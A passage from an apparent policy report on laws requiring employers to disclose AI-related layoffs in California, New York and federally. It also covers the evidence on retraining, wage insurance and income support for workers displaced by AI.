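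The Assembly committee removed most of this in July. It objected that a separate law for AI layoffs would confuse employers, because a community college, for example, would have to give its contractors one kind of notice and its employees another. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, complained that AI layoffs would carry duties that other layoffs of the same size did not. The committee moved the AI questions into the existing WARN notice and dropped the right to bid, the dismissal protection and the retraining disclosure. Later amendments removed the duty to report an end to hiring, and both houses approved the final text on 31 August.

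Once the law takes effect, an employer must put the words "This notice is for a technology displacement" at the top of the notice, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 951* (2026). The employer must also list the number, occupations and location of the layoffs substantially due to AI or other automation, the tasks the technology will take over, and the type of technology. Earlier versions of the bill also required the vendor's name, but this one does not. The state's Employment Development Department will publish summaries of the notices and a quarterly statewide total.

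The signed law therefore gives workers information but no claim to another job. University of California staff have a stronger right under their union contract, which gives those facing layoff access to open positions.

The law may also be hard to enforce. Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* notes that the penalties have not changed. An employer that fails to give notice can owe up to $500 a day and up to 60 days' back pay. But the clause that sets the daily penalty refers to the duty to send the notice, not to the new AI details, so an employer that sends a notice on time but leaves AI out could argue that it owes nothing. The courts would have to decide. But the state's Labor Commissioner can examine a company's books, which makes a false answer riskier.

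The law probably takes effect on 1 January, because its text sets no later date and most California laws take effect on the 1 January after the governor signs them. KQED's *California Will Soon Require Employers to State It Plainly* (2026) gives that date, but Giella gives July 2027.

### Automated dismissals and the state's review

Newsom signed SB 947 on the same day. It bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must back up the decision with other relevant information, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) noted that Newsom had vetoed an earlier version in 2025.

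SB 947 regulates how an employer decides to dismiss someone, not whether AI may take over the job. A company would need a human check before dismissing programmers chosen by software, but a manager could still dismiss all of its programmers because a coding agent now does their work.

California is also reviewing its whole layoff law, the WARN Act. In an executive order of 21 May 2026, Newsom asked the state's labour agency to recommend changes to the Act and to study severance pay and other support for displaced workers. The order also called for a public dashboard of AI's effects based on unemployment claims, which the California tracker described earlier now provides. The Assembly committee said that the order commissions several studies but gives workers no new power over AI in their workplaces.

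### When AI counts as the cause

A layoff usually has several causes, so the number of layoffs reported as AI layoffs depends on how the law defines the link between AI and the job loss. Suppose a firm loses a client and would have dismissed 40 programmers for that reason alone, but dismisses 60 because coding agents let the remaining programmers cover more of the work.

- **"In whole."** Under the June version of SB 951, the firm would report nothing, because the lost client explains most of the layoff.
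- **"In whole or in substantial part."** Under the signed law, it must report if a third of the layoff is a "substantial part", which the law does not define. It would then list 20 jobs.
- **"In full or in part."** Under a bill awaiting Hochul's decision, it has to give an estimate. It could defend 20, or 60 if it thinks AI played some part in every dismissal.

The Assembly committee dropped "in whole" because it doubted that any layoff would be due solely to AI. The newer wording is an improvement, but to comply with it, a firm would have to know how many programmers it would have dismissed without AI agents, which it can't observe.

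California also requires AI to be "replacing or automating employment positions", which excludes some layoffs that people associate with AI. If the law had been in force earlier in 2026, Block's cuts would probably have qualified, since its chief executive said a smaller team using AI tools could do more. Meta could have argued that its cuts did not, because it wrote in its memo that they would help offset investments, and dismissing programmers to pay for data centres does not automate their jobs.

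Employers also explain layoffs differently to different audiences. In a Resume.org survey of 1,000 hiring managers, which the committee cites, 59% said they emphasised AI when explaining layoffs or hiring freezes because it "plays better with stakeholders". Oracle told investors in its June 2026 annual filing that its use of AI had reduced its workforce, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). Yet no company told New York's labour department that AI had contributed to its layoffs there. Employers may therefore exaggerate AI's role to shareholders and play it down to regulators, so counts based on press statements could be too high and mandatory counts too low.

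### New York's bill to count unfilled posts

New York's legislature passed a broader measure in June 2026, the AI Labor Information Act, which would replace the question about a single layoff with an annual report on how AI has affected a company's workforce. It covers businesses in the state with more than 50 employees, and publicly traded ones of any size. By 1 March each year, they would have to estimate how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, and how many had lost or gained hours. They would also report how many positions they had left unfilled.

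This bill is the only one of the state measures that would track reduced hiring, which the Copilot study found to be the main way firms cut junior jobs. But it counts only "previously filled" positions that a company chose not to refill, according to the law firm blog Workplace Privacy Report (2026). It would miss positions that a company planned but never created.

Companies would also have to describe why and how often they use AI, and how people oversee it. The labour department would publish totals by industry, region and company size, not individual companies' answers. A company that fails to report could face a penalty of up to $500 a day, but the department could waive it if the company corrected the failure within 90 days of a warning.

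Senator Michelle Hinchey, who wrote the bill, wanted a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI, but dropped the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money would go. A separate New York proposal, the automation displacement protection act, would go further than the strongest version of SB 951. It would give affected workers a 90-day transition period, with either continued pay or a place on a retraining programme. Employers that deliberately broke the rules could face penalties of up to $10,000 a day.

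Hochul does not appear to have signed the AI Labor Information Act. Press coverage up to early December 2026 reports neither a signature nor a veto, and Giella's survey of state rules on AI layoffs lists the checkbox as New York's only rule. Hochul has until the end of the year to decide.

Governor Hochul introduced the checkbox herself, which suggests that she wants the data. But in November she vetoed another AI bill from the same session, which would have required chatbots to warn that their answers may be wrong. She called it "inflexible" and "one-size-fits-all" (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*). Employers could make a similar complaint about a single reporting form for every industry. Thompson Coburn's *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) suggests that she could sign the bill but negotiate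 a later date for the first reports, which are now due on 1 March 2027.

### The federal proposal

Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a nationwide reporting bill, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, in November 2025. It would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the US Department of Labor about layoffs that are substantially due to AI, and the department would publish the results. The reports would also cover hiring, retraining and positions that employers decide not to fill.

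Two Democrats and a Republican delegate introduced a version in the House in June 2026. Neither chamber has passed the bill, and both versions will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, after which the sponsors would have to reintroduce it. Support from both parties improves its chances. A single national definition would let researchers compare states, which the current mix of wordings doesn't allow.

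### One firm under six sets of rules

Suppose a publicly traded software company with 3,000 employees gives its engineers coding agents. It then lays off 60 programmers in one office within a month and leaves 200 junior posts unfilled over the year. Juniors left 120 of those posts, at a rate of 30 a quarter, and the other 80 are new posts that the company had planned but never created. Its managers admit that AI is the reason for both the layoffs and the unfilled posts. The table shows what would be recorded under each set of rules if the office were in the state concerned.

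| Law or bill | 60 layoffs in an office of 150 | 60 layoffs in an office of 600 | 200 unfilled junior posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal WARN Act | Notice, without AI as a required detail | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York's checkbox | Notice with the box ticked | Nothing | Nothing |
| Connecticut's SB 5 | Notice that links the layoffs to AI | Nothing | Nothing |
| California's SB 951 | Notice listing 60 jobs, their tasks and the type of AI | The same | Nothing |
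| AI Labor Information Act (New York, not yet law) | 60 people displaced | The same | 120 |
| AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act (federal bill) | 60 layoffs | The same | Posts the company decides not to fill |

In the larger office, the 60 programmers are only 10% of the staff, so of the four sets of rules already adopted, only California's would apply. Even then, the company could avoid giving notice by dismissing 30 people in March and 30 in May, since neither round reaches 50 within 30 days. California also doesn't count people who have worked for the company for less than six months of the past year, so if 11 of the 60 were recent recruits, the total would fall to 49 and the company wouldn't need to give notice.

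The rules already adopted would record at most 60 of the 260 jobs (23%) that the company removed or left empty. The New York bill would record 180 (69%). Under California's abandoned hiring notice, the company would have reported 30 jobs, or none if it still hired a few juniors. The notice applied only if an employer permanently stopped hiring for an occupation, and it covered jobs that someone had held in the previous quarter.

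The New York figures would also arrive later than a WARN notice, which is public before the layoff happens. If the company laid off the 60 programmers in January 2027, its report would not be due until March 2028.

### Employers' objections and the unions' reply

Business groups opposed SB 951 even after legislators had weakened it. The California Chamber of Commerce objected to compliance costs, possible penalties, and new duties being imposed before Newsom's review of the WARN Act was complete. Cities, counties and the University of California opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. A coalition of local governments argued that public employers already have to negotiate with unions over technology that affects working conditions, and that a right to bid would conflict with civil service hiring rules. These objections are weak against the signed law, which exempts public employers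 and adds a few lines to a notice that companies already have to send.

Critics of the New York bill raise a more serious problem, which is that employers' answers may be unreliable. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, says companies will answer inconsistently because most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them outright. He would rather the state focus on retraining. Kevin Frazier, an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, warns that inaccurate totals could mislead legislators and suggests that New York get data from AI companies instead. Employers' responses to New York's checkbox support these doubts.

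Unions reply that the state needs to measure job losses to plan for them. The labour groups behind SB 951 called the bill a "small, but crucial first step" and said that researchers could combine the notices with other data. Hinchey and the unions supporting her bill similarly argue in the New York State Senate's *Hinchey, Bronson, Labor Coalition Call for Signing of AI Labor Information Act* (2026) that the reports would show where the state should spend money on training. This is a good argument for collecting data, but it doesn't address the objection that employers' estimates may be wrong.

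The New York bill could help show how AI affects hiring, because companies would also report how they use AI. States already receive quarterly payroll records from employers for unemployment insurance. If the labour department matched these records with the companies' reports, researchers could compare hiring at companies that use AI heavily with hiring at similar companies that don't, as Raymond and Dillon did with GitHub's purchase records. They would not have to rely on companies' own explanations for job cuts. Because companies choose when to adopt AI, researchers would also need something like the contract dates used in the Copilot study to separate AI's effect from other differences between companies.

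## Retraining and wage insurance for displaced workers

Supporters of New York's reporting bill say the state could use its data to decide where to spend money on training. The United States has paid for retraining for decades, and economists have measured the results with unusual care. The most successful programs prepared people for jobs in a particular industry or topped up the pay of those who took a lower-paying job. Nearly all the participants earned far less than programmers do.

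### Who qualifies and what they get

The Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) of 2014 funds two general programmes through local offices called American Job Centers. The Adult programme accepts anyone aged 18 or over, though local offices can give priority to people on low incomes when money is short. The Dislocated Worker programme mainly serves people who have lost a job for any reason and are unlikely to return to their old occupation or industry, so a programmer laid off because of AI can qualify.

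Both programmes help people look for work and offer some of them a free course, but neither replaces lost wages. They serve about 7 million job seekers at a cost of about $1.8 billion, or roughly $260 per person, according to Mathematica, the research firm that evaluated them.

Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) gave more to fewer people. Workers, their union or their employer had to petition the US Department of Labor, which checked whether foreign competition had "contributed importantly" to the layoffs. Losing a job to software did not count. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers* (2022) describes the main benefits:

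- **Training.** The programme paid for courses that prepared people for a new occupation.
- **Income support.** People in training who had used up their unemployment benefit kept receiving the same weekly amount. The two payments together could last up to 130 weeks.
- **Wage insurance.** Workers aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job received half the difference in pay, up to $10,000 over two years.

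Congress let Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) lapse. The programme stopped accepting service workers, such as programmers whose jobs had moved abroad, in July 2021. Since July 2022 the U.S. Department of Labor has been unable to approve new groups of workers, and a Congressional Research Service (2025) briefing confirmed that only earlier participants still receive benefits. Funding before automatic cuts fell from $540 million in 2022 to $30.7 million in 2024, according to the department. By December 2024, 995 petitions covering 150,058 workers were awaiting investigations that the law no longer allows, according to the United Steelworkers' *Trade Adjustment Assistance for Workers (TAA) Program Impacts of Program Termination* (2024).

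In March 2026, 29 House Democrats sponsored a bill to revive the programme, and the bill went to the Ways and Means Committee, according to LegiScan's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026). The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

### A national trial of advice and training

The best test of the general programmes is a randomised trial described in Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers*. It began under the law WIOA replaced, which offered much the same services. Between November 2011 and April 2013, the researchers assigned more than 34,000 job seekers in 28 randomly chosen areas to three groups by lottery.

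| Group | What the programmes offered | Took any training within 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Services open to everyone, such as job listings | 34% |
| Staff help | Basic services and individual help from staff | 41% |
| Full | Basic services, staff help and possible funding for a course | 50% |

Individual help raised earnings. In surveys, the staff-help group reported earning $7,100 (20%) more than the basic group over 30 months. Government employment records show a gain of $3,300 (7%) over 36 months. Both gains are statistically significant. On average, people in the staff-help group reported only 27 more minutes of individual help. Better course choices may also have contributed to the gain, since more of them earned a credential.

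Funding for courses made no measurable difference to earnings, but the trial was poorly suited to detecting one. Only 31% of the full group took a course paid for by the programmes, and many people in the other groups found courses elsewhere, so the full group had only nine more trainees per 100 people than the staff-help group. If a course raised a trainee's pay by $4,000 a year, that gap would raise the full group's average pay by $360, which is hard to distinguish from chance.

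Among people in the full group who trained for a specific occupation, only 41% found a job in it. The trial is a weak guide to how retraining would work for software engineers today, because unemployment was about 8% in 2012 and 77% of participants had no education beyond high school.

### Strict and lenient case investigators

Comparing people who received TAA with people who did not is misleading, because their industries and employers differ. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, got around this by using the Labor Department's nearly random assignment of petitions to investigators, some of whom approved more petitions than others. Similar groups of laid-off workers could therefore get different decisions depending on who handled their case.

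The 2022 version of *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* uses Census Bureau records on 300,000 workers and finds that those whose petitions succeeded earned $50,000 more over ten years than they otherwise would have. They were more likely to be working and earned more when they worked. The yearly gain disappeared by the end of the decade. Hyman attributes the lasting part of the gain to training, not to the extra income support. In the worst-hit regions, the programme also made people more likely to change industry or move to a place with better jobs.

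Critics of the programme cite earlier research. The Heritage Foundation's *Trade Adjustment Assistance* argues that four evaluations have found it ineffective, the fourth being Schochet, D'Amico and colleagues' *Estimated Impacts for Participants in the Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) Program*, conducted by Mathematica and Social Policy Research Associates and published in 2012. People who train full time give up wages at first, so a study that follows them for only a few years can miss later gains. Hyman's method also accounts better for hidden differences between workers, but his estimate covers only borderline petitions, those that a lenient investigator would approve and a strict one would reject.

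### Courses for a particular industry

Sector-based programmes have produced larger gains than general retraining. Sector-based programmes choose an industry with many vacancies, screen applicants for motivation and basic skills, teach them what employers there want, and help them find and keep a job. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations with 6,465 participants, mostly people on low incomes without a college degree.

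| Programme | Main fields | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance (four providers) | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport | 14% | 12%, after six to seven years |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study (three providers) | IT, health care, construction | 29% | Not measured after year 2 |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34%, in year 5 |
| Project Quest | Health care | None, because most were still studying | 15%, in year 11 |

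The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs, not from more people finding work. Per Scholas, a New York provider in two of the evaluations, offers the closest parallel to software. Its IT course in WorkAdvance lasted 15 weeks and cost $4,459 more per person than the services the comparison group used. Participants earned $28,661 more than the comparison group over five years. But another WorkAdvance provider, St. Nick's Alliance, raised earnings very little.

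These trials began before generative AI, and the IT courses prepared people for entry-level technology jobs. Employers have since cut back on hiring beginners for code-intensive work. Per Scholas has adapted before, replacing computer repair courses with broader IT training as demand changed. But no one has yet shown that its earlier results hold in the current job market. Health care training may be safer because the work is less exposed to AI.

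### Topping up lower pay

Wage insurance compensates workers for lower pay in their next job, a loss that training often cannot prevent. Researchers have proposed it since at least the late 1980s, according to *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021). Unlike unemployment benefits, it pays people only once they are back at work, so it rewards them for finding a job sooner.

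Under TAA, only workers aged 50 or over could receive wage insurance. Hyman, Kovak and Leive therefore compared people who lost their jobs when slightly older than 50 with people who were slightly younger and could use only the programme's other benefits. The two groups should otherwise be alike, so a sudden jump in employment at age 50 is probably due to wage insurance. Their data covered 76,500 workers from about 1,000 firms between 2007 and 2014.

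People eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely than ineligible workers to have a job in the first two years, according to *Wage Insurance* (2024), a research summary from the New York Federal Reserve's Liberty Street Economics. That advantage disappeared after four years, but by then eligible workers had earned over $18,000 (26%) more, not counting the subsidy. They did not end up in worse jobs. The government also gained money overall because it collected more tax and paid less in unemployment benefits.

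A national scheme might work less well. Employers who know that many applicants receive a subsidy could offer lower wages and so capture part of it. The workers in the study were also older and less educated than the average displaced worker, and had been with their employers for longer.

The programme would have excluded most programmers because of its age rule and because it paid nothing to anyone earning more than $50,000 a year in their new job. The table shows how these rules would apply to four hypothetical cases.

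| Worker | Old pay | New pay | Half the difference over two years | Actual payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine operator, 55 | $46,000 | $36,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Programmer, 55 | $130,000 | $90,000 | $40,000 | Nothing |
| Programmer, 35 | $130,000 | $48,000 | $82,000 | Nothing |
| Graduate, 22 | None | $36,000 | Cannot be calculated | Nothing |

A 2005 Brookings policy brief proposed extending wage insurance to all permanently displaced workers, including office workers whose jobs had moved abroad, at an estimated cost of roughly $3.5 billion a year, or about $6 billion in today's prices. Covering a programmer's whole wage loss would cost far more per person than covering a factory worker's, so any such plan would need a cap.

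### How retrainable AI-exposed workers are

The most direct evidence on AI and retraining comes from WIOA records. *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?* (Hyman, Lahey and colleagues, 2025) uses data on more than 1.6 million courses that people finished between 2012 and 2023. The records give earnings for three quarters before and after the programme. For some people, the records also list their previous occupation, the one the course was meant to prepare them for and the one they ended up in.

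Hyman and colleagues compared each trainee with a similar person who had received only job-search help. The two had to leave the programme in the same year and come from the same broad occupation group and the same fifth of occupations ranked by AI exposure. The researchers then matched them as closely as possible on age, education, location and other traits.

Trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than matched workers, a gain of about 14%. Trainees from less exposed occupations gained more, and the exposed group's gain was around a quarter smaller than theirs. Exposed workers who trained for AI-intensive jobs gained only about $1,040, 29% less than exposed trainees as a whole. By this measure, a former office clerk would usually do better to train for work that AI barely affects than for work that uses it heavily.

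Hyman and colleagues later extended the data to 1.9 million courses through 2024. In the revised paper, they estimate that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024. They attribute most of it to moves into less exposed occupations and a smaller part to the growth of courses that teach people to work with AI.

These gains are much larger than those in the national trial, possibly because employers were short of staff in the later years, whereas unemployment was high during the trial. Another possible reason is that caseworkers decide who gets a course and may choose more motivated people, which matching on age and education cannot fully correct. The main sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, but Hyman and colleagues report nearly identical results without that restriction. Missing occupation codes are a bigger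 limitation, since only 22% of the records have complete ones.

*Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?* (2026), a paper published on Google DeepMind's website, covers over 23 million Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act (WIOA) records from 2017 to 2023. It finds that participants rarely moved into work less exposed to automation and that many went back to their old field. The paper suggests that part of their wage gain was a natural recovery, because people enter these programmes when their earnings are unusually low.

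The two papers reach different results partly because they measure different things. The DeepMind paper scores occupations by how routine their tasks are, but programming is highly exposed to AI without being especially routine. The paper also covers everyone in the programmes, including people who never took a course. The comparison group in the study by Hyman and colleagues had also just lost earnings, which should remove much of the natural recovery from their estimate. That estimate is therefore better evidence on whether a course helps, while the DeepMind paper is a warning that most participants do not change direction.

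### What this means for programmers and graduates

Programmers are poorly represented in all this evidence. The trainees in the WIOA study had earned an average of about $40,000 a year in 2010 prices. One of the study's co-authors told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that common AI-exposed occupations among them were customer service representatives, cashiers and office clerks. The study ranks computer and mathematical occupations near the top for moving people into more AI-intensive work, but the few technology workers who use these programmes may be very different from senior engineers.

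Retraining can replace only a small part of a programmer's lost pay. A gain of $3,000 a quarter is $12,000 a year, which is less than a tenth of a $130,000 salary and well under a fifth even with a generous allowance for inflation. Workers also need income during the course, and California's unemployment benefit pays at most $450 a week, or 18% of that salary. Giving up job hunting for a long course therefore makes less sense for people who earned more.

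*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* scores 300 occupations on workers' ability to cope with losing a job. Of the 34.7 million workers in the quarter most exposed to AI, 23.9 million (69%) are in occupations with above-median scores. This suggests that many software developers could change jobs without a public programme, although the scores are occupational averages and a poor guide to how an individual with a mortgage and outdated skills would cope.

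Graduates who have never had a job do not qualify for most of these schemes, because they have not been laid off, as dislocated workers must have been, and have no previous wage to insure. The Adult programme accepts them, but it gives priority to poorer applicants, and computing graduates already have the kind of knowledge a short course teaches. They mainly lack experience, which they used to gain by doing simple tasks at firms. Year Up comes closest to providing that experience, with six months of classes followed by a six-month internship at a large employer. It was tested on young adults with a high school education, so a version for graduates would need its own trial.

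### Short courses and new federal guidance

The main new US measure extends Pell grants, federal grants for students from lower-income families, to job training courses lasting 8 to 15 weeks. Congress created these "Workforce Pell" grants in the tax and spending law of July 2025, and they became available on 1 July 2026. To qualify, a course must lead to work that is in demand in the state, at least 70% of students must complete it, and at least 70% must then find a job.

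Those conditions aim to exclude the kind of training that failed in the past, but they have slowed the program's start. Just before the launch, only 12 states had set up a process for colleges to apply, and colleges were finding that few of their courses qualified (Nadworny, 2026, *'Workforce Pell' kicks off, but colleges find that few programs qualify*). Colleges were still seeking approval at the end of August (ABC News, 2026, *As Pell grants expand, students see openings to afford short-term job training*).

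The grants suit displaced programmers badly because eligibility normally depends on family income from two years earlier. Someone who has just lost a well-paid job still appears to have a high income unless the college agrees to adjust the figure.

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told the Labor Department to use existing money for rapid retraining of people who lose jobs to AI, and to help states identify which workers count as dislocated. The plan created no new entitlement. By mid-2026, the United States had more ways to pay for short courses than in 2024, but it had not replaced the income support or wage insurance provided under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA).

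### Singapore's SkillsFuture

Singapore pays for training before people lose their jobs. Since 2016, its SkillsFuture programme has given every citizen aged 25 or over a credit of S$500 (about $390) to spend on approved courses. In 2024, the government added S$4,000 for citizens aged 40 or over, mainly for courses that improve job prospects. Since 2025, people in that age group who take selected full-time courses can also receive half their average pay, up to S$3,000 a month, for as long as two years.

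The allowance is more useful to a programmer than anything the United States offers. A programmer who earned S$8,000 a month would get S$3,000 a month, or 38% of their old pay. The Californian programmer would get 18%, normally for six months. A separate payment for people who lose their jobs, worth up to S$6,000 over six months, would exclude the S$8,000 earner because it is limited to those who earned S$5,000 a month or less.

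SkillsFuture Singapore, the agency that runs the programme, counted about 260,000 people who used their credit in 2024, up from 192,000 the year before. The 2024 figure is roughly a tenth of those eligible. Including courses arranged by employers, about 555,000 people took part in training the agency supported.

SkillsFuture's effect on pay is harder to measure, because every citizen over 25 receives the basic credit, which leaves no natural comparison group. The S$4,000 top-up would be easier to test, since economists could compare people just above and below 40, as Hyman, Kovak and Leive did at age 50. Open subsidies also need checks against fraud. In 2017, the authorities uncovered a criminal group that had used shell companies to claim nearly S$40 million for courses.

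Singapore's model reaches people who are still employed, including programmers whose work is changing. It does less for new graduates, who must wait until they turn 25 for a credit that would barely cover a short course.

### If demand falls in every exposed job

Training can only move people into jobs that exist. Suppose that 150 people compete for 100 vacancies, and the government trains 50 of them. If employers hire the trained people first, all 50 find work, and the other 100 people compete for the remaining 50 jobs. A trial comparing the two groups would find that training raised the chance of employment from 50% to 100%, even though 100 people would have jobs with or without the training.

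A French experiment with job-search help for young people found this effect where unemployment was high but not where it was low. Katz and colleagues argue that sector programmes should do less of this harm because they focus on industries that are short of workers and teach skills that employers provide too little of, for fear that rivals will poach the staff. The gains in the WIOA study also came mostly from years when workers were scarce. However, a review of over 200 evaluations by Card and colleagues, which Hyman and colleagues discuss, suggests that such programmes work better when jobs are scarce.

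Current US data are mixed on whether displaced workers have other jobs to move into. In ADP's payroll records, employment of young people in occupations less exposed to AI grew by about 10% between late 2022 and mid-2026. But hiring across the economy stalled in November 2026. Retraining is a reasonable response while AI reduces demand in only some occupations. If it reduces demand in most office work at once, displaced clerks, accountants and programmers will compete for the same places in nursing and the trades, and the remaining options will be policies that share out work or income.

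Shorter hours would spread the remaining work among more people. Senator Bernie Sanders's Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act, introduced in 2024, would cut the standard US week from 40 to 32 hours over four years without reducing pay. That would raise the cost of an hour's work by 25%. If AI also made each hour 25% more productive, firms would get the same output for the same wage bill, and employees would receive the gain as time off. But Danish workers who used chatbots saved only about 3% of their time, or a little over an hour a week. Most employers would therefore face higher costs, and some would respond by hiring fewer people. The bill also relies on overtime pay, and federal law exempts most well-paid programmers from overtime rules.

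Income support could last longer and cover more causes of job loss. The Century Foundation, a think tank, has proposed turning Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA) into a universal programme for workers displaced by trade, technology or major changes in government policy. The Labor Department would keep a list of occupations affected by automation, and workers would apply alone or as a group. Eligibility would not depend on employers admitting that AI caused a layoff, but the programme could also cover programmers who lost their jobs for other reasons.

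Under TAA's old rules, a displaced worker who drew $450 a week for the 104 weeks after six months of ordinary unemployment benefit would receive $46,800 in extra support. Paying that to all 142,393 people whose layoffs US employers attributed to AI from January to November 2026 would cost roughly $6.7 billion. In 2021, only 51% of TAA participants took the training that the payments required, so actual spending might be about half that, plus the cost of courses.

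Such a programme would still miss graduates. Basic income would reach them, because it does not depend on having lost a job. Andrew Yang, a candidate in the 2020 US presidential election, proposed $1,000 a month for every adult. For about 270 million adults, that would cost roughly $3.2 trillion a year before any savings on other benefits.

A tax on AI could pay for some of this. In 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, suggested a "token tax" that would give the government about 3% of AI companies' revenue from their models to redistribute. At that rate, funding general wage insurance on the 2005 Brookings plan, which would cost $6 billion in today's prices, would take $200 billion of taxable AI revenue. Funding Yang's basic income would take more than $100 trillion, which is most of the world's annual output.

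This kind of tax is easier to collect than a tax on companies that replace workers, an idea Senator Hinchey dropped in New York, because nobody has to prove why a job disappeared. It would also fall equally on firms that use AI to help their programmers and firms that use it to replace them. At 3%, it would be too small to change many hiring decisions, so its value would depend almost entirely on how the government spent the money.
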